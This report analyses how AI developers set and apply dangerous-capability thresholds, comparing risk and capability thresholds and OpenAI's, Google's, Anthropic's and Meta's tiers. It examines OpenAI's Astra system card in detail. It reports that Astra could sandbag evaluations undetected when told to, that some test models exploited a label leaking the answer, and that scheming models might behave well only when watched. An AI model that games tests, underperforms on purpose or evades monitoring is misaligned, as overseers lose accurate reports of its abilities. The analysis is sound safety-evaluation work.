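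To turn such a limit into a capability threshold, a company builds a risk model, which maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to the harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. In an invented example, 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon. One percent of groups complete the necessary laboratory work, and 0.1 percent of those complete the remaining steps. Each group therefore has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and the chance that any group succeeds in a given year is about 0.02 percent. Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of at most 0.01 percentage points, to 0.03 percent. If the AI model helps only with the laboratory work, it can raise the success rate there from 1 percent to at most 1.5 percent without exceeding the limit. The capability threshold would then be the ability to raise a group's chance of completing the laboratory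 work by half.

This result depends strongly on the number of groups. The same limit would permit a laboratory success rate of 6 percent with 2 groups a year, but only 1.05 percent with 200. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have the intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and what they can do, while companies know more about the models.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless consider risk thresholds more principled, because they limit harm itself, while capability thresholds limit only something that tends to go with it. Risk thresholds also let a company use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons. If it sets capability thresholds separately in each domain, it may accept far more risk in one than in the other without noticing. Fixing a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever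 risk it found was acceptable. They add that companies tend to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and to neglect how likely that is. This can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model, or society may improve its defences.

Koessler and colleagues argue against relying on risk thresholds mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks well. Past incidents provide little data, and the worst events are the rarest. A company that may release its model only if the estimate is low also has a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest dividing a risk into stages and asking different assessors about each, so that no single assessor can control the overall estimate. Even with perfect estimates, people would have to agree on the limit, and existing limits differ enormously. The acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges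 from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

They conclude that companies should base decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now, and that risk thresholds should inform the capability thresholds without determining them. A company might keep a capability threshold that is too lenient by its own risk estimates, because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it also allows some of the after-the-fact reasoning that a fixed limit was supposed to prevent.

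Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, respond differently to the same uncertainty. They concede that a novice's access to knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of using it. But because nobody can estimate that chance reliably, they set the threshold low, at the point where a model is substantially more useful for malicious work on such weapons than sources like the scientific literature. In the invented example, they would plan for 200 groups. For models with published weights, which anybody can run and alter, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to a human expert's level. Koessler and colleagues worry more about restricting useful abilities. The disagreement is largely about whether it is worse to restrict too much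 or too little, and better tests of the models would not settle it.

In the Berkeley report, Raman and colleagues also define "substantial" as more than detectable, because a large enough study can find a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter. They also don't want to punish developers for building sensitive tests. They mention that a tester might detect a 10 percent gain on one measure, such as accuracy, without calling it significant. Their definition excludes the smallest effects but doesn't specify how large an effect must be to count as substantial.

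Any measure of added help also needs a baseline, and Raman and colleagues warn against using other available models as the only one. If each new model were allowed to raise attackers' success by 10 percent over the previous model, ten models in a row would multiply it by about 2.6, although no single step looked large. Google avoids this problem in its definitions by comparing its models with a world without generative AI. But it considers what other companies' public models can do when it judges whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, so gradual increases could still affect the decision to release a model.

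The two groups largely agree on who should set the limits. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate choice, and Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of experts wanted third parties to set them.

### The tiers in force

The table compares the main definitions. A definition is disjunctive if a model can meet it in any one of several ways.

| Developer and tier | What puts a model in the tier | Form of the definition |
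|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm | A matter of degree |
| OpenAI, Critical, for cybersecurity | It can carry out either of two kinds of autonomous attack work | Disjunctive, with several conditions in each alternative |
| Google, Critical Capability Level for cybersecurity | It gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A matter of degree |
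| Google, Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness | It has enough of both abilities that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | Conjunctive, with a matter of degree in each part |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | It gives significant help with known weapons (CB-1) or novel ones (CB-2) | A matter of degree |
| Meta, High | Releasing it could substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Disjunctive across scenarios, a matter of degree within each |
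| Meta, Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to any scenario, or releasing it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Disjunctive, with two conditions in the second alternative |

OpenAI generally defines a model as Critical if it could open up unprecedented ways of causing severe harm. The definition for cybersecurity is more specific, as Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains. A model qualifies if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Each alternative is demanding because a model has to meet all of its conditions.

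When OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached Critical, it paraphrased the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is looser than requiring no human involvement, since a model that needed a person's advice twice during an attack would meet the paraphrase but arguably not the threshold. The threshold's definition dates from April 2025, and Help Net Security still cited that version on October 27, 2026, two months after the first report that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

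Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its thresholds on an analysis of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. It defines each Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause the harm. Taken literally, this is a conjunctive rule, since removing any capability from a minimal set would make the harm impossible. With several paths, it would have the same structure as Irregular's routes, where a model has to meet every requirement of at least one route. But Google does not publish the sets. Its published threshold for cybersecurity is only that the model provides "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm at severe scale, so an outsider who knew every test result would still have to guess how much uplift Google considers sufficient.

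Two of Google's thresholds concern research on AI itself. A model reaches the lower one if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Because this must already have happened, a test before the model's first use cannot show that the model has crossed the threshold. Google says it may use information about its own rate of progress alongside its tests. To reach the higher threshold, a model must be able to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. The word "any" makes this definition strict, since a model that could replace nine teams out of ten would remain below the threshold.

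Anthropic separates its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by novelty. CB-1 concerns significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 significant help with novel ones. A model past CB-1 could therefore become much more useful for making known weapons without reaching CB-2. Pistillo points out that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, left the highest thresholds for the company to define later. Meta uses similar labels for its outcomes, but they mean different things. The closest match to CB-2 is Meta's CB 3, the development of high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities.

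Meta's Critical tier is unusual because a model's rating can depend on whether safeguards would work. Meta normally rates a model before adding any safeguards. But one of the two routes into the Critical tier requires both that releasing the model would enable an attack that could not otherwise happen and that Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of release. Two equally capable models could therefore receive different ratings if Meta planned to offer one through a monitored app and publish the other's weights.

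Most of these definitions depend on a word of degree. Meta puts a model in the High tier if the model contributes substantially to any one of Meta's scenarios. Whether this is stricter than a rule that requires several depends on how much help Meta's assessors count as substantial. If they expect twice as much, a longer list of scenarios may not make the tier any easier to reach. Meta's scenario for software flaws is more precise. It covers the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that expert teams would need a month or more, on average, to find. The scenario names no benchmark, but testers can estimate how long experts take, which gives them something to measure.

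### How many tiers should there be?

Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators build tiers by setting more than one limit on risk. Many industries use two. An activity whose risk is above the higher limit may not go ahead, and one below the lower limit needs no further measures. Between the two, a company must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A third limit would be useful only if the tier it added called for a different response.

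OpenAI applied the same logic in 2025 when it cut its risk levels from four to two, explaining that each remaining level corresponds to specific commitments. The old boundary between Low and Medium had not affected whether OpenAI could release a model. Removing that boundary saves effort and prevents arguments over ratings that would change nothing, but it also means treating all models below High alike.

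A year later, Google added Tracked Capability Levels because it had come to see significant risks below its Critical Capability Levels. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help that could lead to significant but not severe harm. The other covers a model that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to threaten human control. Google has not added such levels for cybersecurity or manipulation. The new levels have lighter safeguards. A model at a Critical Capability Level needs a safety case, a structured argument that its release is acceptably safe, while a model at a Tracked Capability Level needs only an assessment of the remaining risk. The two companies moved in opposite directions, but both changes follow the principle that a tier should have its own consequences.

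The top tier can also cover a wide range of capabilities, because it has no upper limit. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which Help Net Security reports is also at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI suggests using this cheap model for tasks such as entering invoices into accounting software, and recommends Astra or another model for the most complex coding. Terra and Astra may differ considerably in what they could do for an attacker, but OpenAI has no higher tier to separate them. Even a later model ten times as useful to an attacker as Astra would be in the same tier.

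### Why not use benchmark scores as boundaries?

A few policies have used benchmark scores directly. In 2024 Magic, a company that builds AI models for programming, committed to introducing a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations once a model exceeded 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Anyone with access to the model could check whether it had exceeded that score.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the best, extends the idea to several benchmarks. The developer sets a maximum score for each one, covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming as well as biology and cyberattacks. Its model counts as safe for now if it stays below every maximum and the developer has not trained it specially on chemical or biological data. Exceeding any one maximum ends that status. This rule produces many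 false alarms, but they do little harm because the developer only has to start more intensive testing. The template then defines thresholds for the dangerous abilities themselves in words instead of scores.

METR advised setting the maximums well below the scores of human experts and of the leading models of early 2024. For example, on a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, experts scored 79 percent and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.1 percent. Magic's threshold was close to the best models' scores from the start, since the template lists a LiveCodeBench score of 48.8 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems from the spring of 2024. Leading models have long since passed such levels. Developers can't use a threshold that every new model exceeds to decide which models need stronger safeguards, so the largest developers rely on descriptions, which remain usable when a benchmark becomes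 too easy. Meta gives a similar reason for starting from outcomes, which it expects to change less than its models' abilities.

These frameworks use benchmark scores mainly to decide when a model needs closer examination. Google uses general benchmarks, among other evidence, to decide whether a new version of a model has improved enough to need another full assessment. Meta has no fixed set of tests, but it typically starts testing for cybersecurity risks once a model reaches a certain level of coding ability. METR's template uses scores in much the same way.

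In November 2026, OpenAI proposed basing shared limits partly on perplexity, which would again give numbers a larger role in setting boundaries. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman want the limits to be adjustable as confidence in safety techniques grows, but they don't say how anyone would enforce them. Adjustable limits would avoid the problem with Magic's 50 percent threshold. But if companies could revise a number whenever their models approached it, it would offer little more certainty than a word such as "substantial".

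### Intermediate steps

Pistillo would instead replace vague thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities a model must have before it can have a more dangerous one. His example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model that can't tell when people are testing it, for instance, can't choose to behave well only during tests. Developers would agree on the precursors of each dangerous ability and attach safeguards to them, giving developers more levels and earlier warning. Outsiders could also check a narrow ability more easily than "meaningfully improved assistance".

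Pistillo considers the objections that experts understand these abilities too poorly to agree on a list, and that models would change faster than the list could, since an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. Another objection is that clarifying the existing thresholds might be easier than breaking each one into parts. He replies that companies could start with the precursors experts already agree on, working through the Frontier Model Forum, and leave standards bodies to complete the list.

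A missing precursor is much stronger evidence than one that is present. If a dangerous ability requires five precursors and a model has only four, the model cannot have that ability, provided that the list is right. But having one precursor may mean very little. Breaking into networks, for example, requires some programming skill, which almost every current language model has. A developer that introduced burdensome safeguards at the first precursor would restrict nearly everything it made, so it would need a threat model to decide how many precursors should trigger them.

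The argument from a missing precursor also works best for a model that acts alone, since a human attacker can often supply what the model lacks. This may be why Google's closest equivalent concerns loss of control rather than weapons. Its Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness is below its thresholds for automating AI research and requires two component abilities together. Google must periodically assess any model that reaches this level for misalignment risk, including risk from the model's use inside Google. Unlike Pistillo, Google keeps its higher thresholds alongside this earlier step.

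## How does a developer turn a battery of tests into a tier?

Companies describe most capability thresholds in words, so someone has to decide whether a set of test results amounts to "meaningful assistance". OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on how the company tested the model, shows in detail how one developer does this. OpenAI put Astra in the Critical tier for cybersecurity, in the High tier for biological and chemical weapons, and below the High tier for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. In biology it compared scores with numerical cut-offs, while in cybersecurity it relied more on what experts saw the model do.

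### The High tier in biology

The High threshold in biology covers models that could help novices make a known biological threat. OpenAI assumes these novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up by doing experiments and rarely write down. It therefore runs four written tests of that knowledge, alongside red teaming, outside testing and earlier uplift studies in laboratories. It also uses the biology results as indicators of chemical weapons risk, because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could therefore get too low a rating.

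| Test | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Indicative threshold | On raw score | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% | Above | Above |
| ProtocolQA (open-ended) | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% | Below | Below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% | Below | Above |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% | Above | Above |

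All four cut-offs come from the performance of human experts. The virology test has 322 questions, each with a laboratory scenario and four to ten statements, and a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the questions, gave them to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1 percent. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 percent, which OpenAI rounds to 31 percent and uses as an estimate of the 80th percentile.

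OpenAI recruited its own experts for two of the other tests. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about serious errors in well-known published protocols, and 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience set the cut-off at 54 percent. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about 52 protocols that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that are not available online. Twelve experts with doctorates took it, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4 percent.

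The tacit knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions. Its cut-off is 80 percent, the score OpenAI gets by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. A group's most common answer is usually right more often than a typical member's, so this cut-off may be harder to reach than one based on the 80th percentile.

The tier concerns novices, but the cut-offs are based on expert performance because OpenAI thinks expertise is what novices lack. A model that answers better than most experts could supply the missing knowledge, at least in writing. The trial with 153 participants described above gives a reason to doubt that a novice could then use the advice at a laboratory bench. OpenAI acknowledges this, but treats Astra as High as a precaution and says further laboratory studies may change the conclusion.

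Astra failed only ProtocolQA, mainly because the experts were much better at published protocols than at the unpublished ones in TroubleshootingBench. Astra's raw scores on the two tests are only 7 points apart, while the experts' cut-offs are almost 18 points apart.

Astra exceeded two of the four cut-offs on its raw scores and three after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI cites the count of three but doesn't say how many would have been enough for a High rating. An average would also have supported that rating, since Astra's scores exceeded the cut-offs by an average of 1.9 points before the adjustment and 15.1 points after it. Only a rule requiring all four results to exceed their cut-offs would have left Astra below High.

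The count may change with the next revision of the battery. OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, and is considering retiring both. Retiring them would leave one test above its cut-off and one below, so a rule that required a majority would no longer put Astra in the High tier, even though the model had not changed.

### Counting refusals as correct answers

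OpenAI trains its models to refuse or only partly answer some biology requests that could serve either research or weapons. A raw score counts these responses as failures, even though an attacker might get around the refusals. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal and every deliberately partial answer as a success, and calls this a conservative upper bound.

The adjustment changes the result of only one test, the tacit knowledge test. Astra's raw score corresponds to 38 correct answers out of 60, and its adjusted score to 54, because the adjustment counts the 16 questions it refused as correct. The cut-off of 80 percent requires 48 correct answers, so Astra would have had to answer at least 10 of those 16 correctly. If it had guessed, with four choices per question, it would have got about four right and stayed below the cut-off. But it got 86 percent of the other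 44 questions right, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the 16. OpenAI's verdict on this test is therefore plausible, provided that the questions Astra refused were not much harder than the rest.

SecureBio, which also tested Astra before its release, calculates the share of correct answers among only the questions a model did not refuse. If the raw scores on OpenAI's four tests gave no credit for refusals, this method gives Astra about 60 percent on virology, 43 percent on ProtocolQA, 86 percent on tacit knowledge and 57 percent on TroubleshootingBench. Astra would again exceed three of the four cut-offs, so the verdict does not depend on the extreme assumption that it knew every answer it withheld.

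The adjusted score is a poor guide to progress, however. A model that refused every question would score 100 percent, and training a model to refuse more often would raise its score without making it more capable. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to refusal training. An upper bound is useful for a gate, where the main worry is missing a dangerous model, but on a scale used to compare successive models it would make better-protected models look more dangerous than their predecessors.

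Testers can avoid the problem with a helpful-only version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. OpenAI reports results from such a version for most of its Critical tests in biology. SecureBio used one for some of its longer tasks, including a test of whether an AI agent can rebuild biological AI models from published papers. In that test, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

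SecureBio's results were mixed. Astra set a record of 57.8 percent on the virology test, but scored about the same as Sol on a test about human pathogens and 6 points lower on another. OpenAI gives no indicative thresholds for these tests, so readers can't tell how much the results influenced the tier.

### The Critical tier in biology

A model reaches Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. OpenAI uses a different battery for this tier rather than a higher cut-off on the same tests. The four tests in this battery measure how well a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, which OpenAI treats as a stand-in for the ability to design something new.

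| Test | What the model predicts | Measure | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, helpful-only | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a viral shell package | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 | not given | 0.529 |
| SHP2 protein function | How single changes affect a human protein | R², averaged over three datasets | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
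| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | How existing viral proteins interact with mammalian receptors | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations appear next in a virus of bacteria | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | not given |

None of the results crossed its threshold. The helpful-only version did slightly better than the ordinary one on two tests and worse on a third, so refusals are unlikely to explain the low scores.

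OpenAI could not set these cut-offs the way it set the High ones, because it had no human expert scores on the same tasks. For the capsid test, it followed advice from internal and outside experts. Its only point of comparison was a simple method, based on an openly available protein model, that scores 0.288. Astra got about three quarters of the way from that baseline to the threshold. For the other three tests, OpenAI held internal discussions and surveyed 14 outside experts. For the co-evolution test, it also used an empirical baseline that predicts from the genes, regions and exact mutations that changed repeatedly in other lines of the experiment.

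OpenAI says that setting a threshold was difficult for each of the three new tests, and it calls its approach preliminary. The capsid and SHP2 thresholds are both 0.60, but the capsid test uses a rank correlation, which measures how closely the predicted order matches the true one, while the SHP2 test uses R², which measures the share of the variation that the predictions explain. In the simplest case, an R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, so the SHP2 threshold is probably stricter.

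The gap on the co-evolution test is larger than it looks because the score, negative log-likelihood, is logarithmic. The score falls as a model gives more probability to the mutations that later appeared. If it is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, the helpful-only version would have to give those mutations about 24 times as much probability to reach the threshold.

Low scores on these tests are stronger evidence against placing a model in the Critical tier than high scores would be for placing it there. In the SHP2 test, for instance, the model receives measurements for about half of the mutations and has to predict the rest, which is much easier than designing something from scratch. A model that does well might still fail at design, but it is unlikely to succeed at design if it can't make these predictions.

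Even so, all four tests concern novel design, which is only one of the five bottlenecks OpenAI listed after a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. The others are creative ideation, help with laboratory work, help with operations, and laboratory automation. Low scores on the design tests are enough to rule out Critical if every route to a new biological threat requires the model to do the design work. But an expert who could already design a threat might need a model for something else, and these tests would not show whether Astra could provide it.

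OpenAI also published final results from two design tests that it was retiring, and Astra scored below the threshold on both. In one, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. OpenAI deliberately didn't say that only one does, but some interim versions of the model worked it out from a label in the test environment that contained the words "single_true". A model that knew this could presumably have scored 20 percent by guessing, against a threshold of 30 percent. Astra scored zero, compared with 7.6 percent for Sol. The other test asked for DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, and a computer model scored the answers. OpenAI was concerned that a capable model might learn to copy the scoring model's mistakes instead of getting better at biology.

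The two biology verdicts reveal little about OpenAI's aggregation rule. OpenAI assigned a High rating when three of four results supported it, and did not assign a Critical rating when none of four did. A rule requiring any one, any two or any three of the four would have produced both verdicts. These rules would lead to different ratings for a model that exceeded only one of the four Critical cut-offs, and OpenAI has not said how it would rate such a model.

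### Critical for cybersecurity

A model reaches the cyber threshold if it meets either of the two conditions described in the previous section, but OpenAI gives no formula for deciding from test results whether a condition is met. It used six automated benchmarks, four of them public, and mentions no indicative threshold for any of them in explaining its verdict. It had retired the two tests it used for the High tier because models had saturated both.

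Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. This score could not establish whether Astra had reached the threshold, because both OpenAI's paraphrase of the threshold and its first condition concern previously unknown flaws. The score may also have been too high, because on one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

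OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, according to *Path to Astra*. Astra again succeeded far more often than Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. The other benchmarks also showed large gains. Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges in an internal test that imitates parts of OpenAI's own systems, while Sol solved one. On a test of analysing programs without their source code, Astra solved 99.2 percent when OpenAI took the best of four attempts, compared with 68.7 percent for Sol.

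These results show that Astra is much better than Sol, but not that it reaches the Critical tier. To judge that, OpenAI relied heavily on experiments with real software. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, common research tools, access to the web and up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. In most current work of this kind, by contrast, a human researcher points the agent at a promising area and stops it from following dead ends.

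Astra attacked a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and gained full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes an attack that combined several flaws, while OpenAI's system card says that Astra used one.

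The browser experiment also shows how hard it can be to apply the words "without human intervention". Humans noticed that the first success was against an easier target and told Astra to try again. They had made the mistake themselves when preparing the experiment, and they gave Astra no technical help. A strict assessor could still object that Astra did not recognise on its own that its work was incomplete.

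OpenAI says it believes Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution. The cybersecurity conclusion is firmer, even though the rules in that domain are less formal, because an expert can check directly whether an attack on a browser worked, while nobody can run an equivalent experiment with a biological weapon.

### Do Irregular's results contradict OpenAI's verdict?

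Irregular, the security company whose method of routes and minimum levels is described above, also tested Astra. On its FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. In some of the solved challenges, Astra used previously unknown flaws to attack browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, called Elite.

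That seems to conflict with a threshold that requires success against hardened systems. Part of the difference may come from how the word "hardened" is used. OpenAI describes its browser and operating system as hardened, while Irregular refers to fully hardened targets, and the system card doesn't explain how the two standards compare. A normal public release of a browser might meet OpenAI's description but not Irregular's.

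The conditions also differed. Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access, its highest reasoning effort, dozens of subordinate agents and more than a day to work. OpenAI does not report how much time or computation Irregular allowed. Astra might have solved some of the Elite challenges under OpenAI's conditions.

One verified attack on a hardened browser proves that Astra can carry out such an attack, while a failed attempt shows only that Astra did not succeed with the tools and time it had. Irregular's results therefore cannot overturn OpenAI's experiments, because failure against one target does not disprove an earlier success against another.

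The first condition for Critical requires success against many hardened critical systems, but OpenAI describes two targets. Two successes are weak evidence for "many", and Irregular's lack of success on fully hardened targets weakens the case further. The second condition requires a new end-to-end attack strategy against hardened targets, with the model given only a general goal, and does not specify a number of systems. The browser experiment comes fairly close to this, but the experts chose the target and supplied its source code, and an assessor would have to decide whether breaking into one program counts as an end-to-end attack. OpenAI does not say which condition Astra met, though its public summary follows the first in mentioning many well-protected systems.

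Irregular's other results fit either interpretation. On CyScenarioBench, a suite of ten long attack exercises, Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, but it solved nine at least once, which would matter most to an attacker who could try many times. It also solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges. Its success rate was 100 percent at exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks but only 52 percent at avoiding detection, which would limit an attacker who had to remain unnoticed.

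On balance, the two sets of findings are compatible, but they support a narrower claim than the one in OpenAI's public summary. Astra can break some well-defended systems on its own, but how many is uncertain. OpenAI's choice of tier is reasonable if the alternative was to wait for more examples, since stronger safeguards do less harm than discovering the extent of the ability after release.

### Below the line in self-improvement

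OpenAI ran five tests for AI self-improvement, which cover debugging research experiments, writing fast code for OpenAI's own chips, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving existing models with further training, and competing in machine-learning contests. OpenAI mentions an indicative threshold only for the debugging test, which uses 41 real bugs that came up in its own research and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix.

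Astra scored 78.05 percent, or 32 of the 41 bugs, which was below the threshold for High. OpenAI doesn't state the threshold in the text of the card, so a reader can't tell whether Astra missed it by one bug or by several. In biology, by contrast, a raw score of 48.44 percent on TroubleshootingBench was comfortably above the cut-off. Readers therefore can't infer a tier from a percentage unless the developer also publishes the cut-off for that test.

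OpenAI's other reasons for its verdict are qualitative. Astra still fails on some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve, and speeding up a small training run doesn't show that it could design and manage a very large one. These arguments are sensible, but they describe what Astra lacks without defining how much it would need to improve to reach High.

A verdict that a model falls below a threshold is also reliable only if the model was trying. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), testers who pushed Astra to evade monitoring found that it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI had told it to do this, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. The result still gives more reason to doubt the low scores than the high ones, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake a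 working browser attack when experts check it.

### How Anthropic and Google reach their verdicts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, bases its biology rating mainly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes it as one of two configurations of Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.

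A disqualifying weakness works like a conjunctive rule, since no strength elsewhere can make up for it. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit how far the model could replace scarce human experts. Looking for them seems closer to the actual threat than counting benchmarks, because someone trying to make a novel weapon would presumably need a collaborator without such weaknesses. But to apply the rule to another model, an outsider would have to know which weaknesses are disqualifying and how bad each one has to be.

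Anthropic also uses automated tests. The July 2026 system card for its earlier model Claude Opus 5 lists separate groups of them for CB-1 and CB-2. The CB-2 tests consist of modelling and designing RNA sequences and predicting how well AAV capsids package. OpenAI also uses a capsid test for its Critical tier, so the two companies independently chose similar evidence for the more dangerous level. Neither company bases its verdict on a capsid score alone.

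Judging a new model by comparison with an earlier one saves work, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier verdict. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a blogger who reviews system cards, describes how Anthropic used such comparisons for Opus 5. Anthropic treated the model as having passed any threshold that earlier models had passed. It also judged Opus 5 to be about as capable as Mythos, and therefore below the thresholds Mythos had not passed. Mowshowitz finds this reasonable but objects that the tests of autonomy are fully saturated, which leaves Anthropic relying on general impressions. Raman and colleagues warn that small increases can also add up unnoticed over a series of such comparisons.

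Anthropic's numerical criterion for research on AI itself is a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Applying it takes judgement, because someone has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. Anthropic's internal measures do not show such a doubling for Opus 5.5, and it considers the model far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. The executive summary does not say how much acceleration Anthropic did measure. OpenAI's card, by contrast, gives a score of 78.05 percent but no cut-off.

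In cybersecurity, where Anthropic's policy has no threshold, the company reports performance without assigning a tier. Opus 5.5 equalled or exceeded both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card, and Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic still chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of the model's capabilities. This is closer to using a score than a gate, because the safeguards depend on capability even though the model has not crossed a formal threshold.

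Anthropic seems to have moved in this direction deliberately. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, so verdicts from before and after an update may not mean the same thing.

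Google makes more explicit use of early warnings. In February 2026 its model Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it, but did not provide the level of uplift that the Critical Capability Level requires. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks AI companies' documents, quotes this verdict from the model card. Google said it would continue to apply safeguards in the domain. Reaching the alert threshold did not move the model into the higher tier, because Google judged uplift separately. Its verdict was the same for both models, even though it found the newer one more capable.

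Google DeepMind describes its overall process as a holistic assessment, in which it identifies risks, analyses the model's capabilities and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its framework also calls for attention to abilities that matter in every domain, such as reasoning, tool use and scientific understanding. A count of tests passed could not replace this assessment, because some of the evidence does not belong to any one domain's battery.

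Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) follows this structure for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports separate assessments for the Critical Capability Level and the lower Tracked Capability Level, further tests with fixed questions, independent testing, and a check for whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed. OpenAI similarly uses different batteries for High and Critical.

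In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi welcomes the report's length of 217 pages but complains that he often had no way to tell what the scores meant. He also accuses Google of switching which older model it compared Argon with so that Argon always came out ahead. He says Google concluded that it could not rule out that Argon had reached several of its thresholds. That wording requires evidence of safety, so a model can be treated more strictly either because it did well on the tests or because the tests were inconclusive.

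## How reliable is a verdict close to the line?

If a developer repeated a test with different questions, a model that first scored 30 points below the cut-off would almost certainly stay below it, but one that scored two points below might not. When a score is close to a cut-off, errors that would otherwise be harmless can change the model's risk tier. Some of these errors would average out with more testing, but others push scores mainly in one direction.

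| Source of error | Effect on the estimate of the model's ability | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Few questions | Up or down | More questions |
| Variation between runs | Up or down | Repeated attempts at each question |
| Incomplete elicitation | Down | Better tools, more computation, further training |
| Leaked answers or clues | Up | New, unpublished questions |
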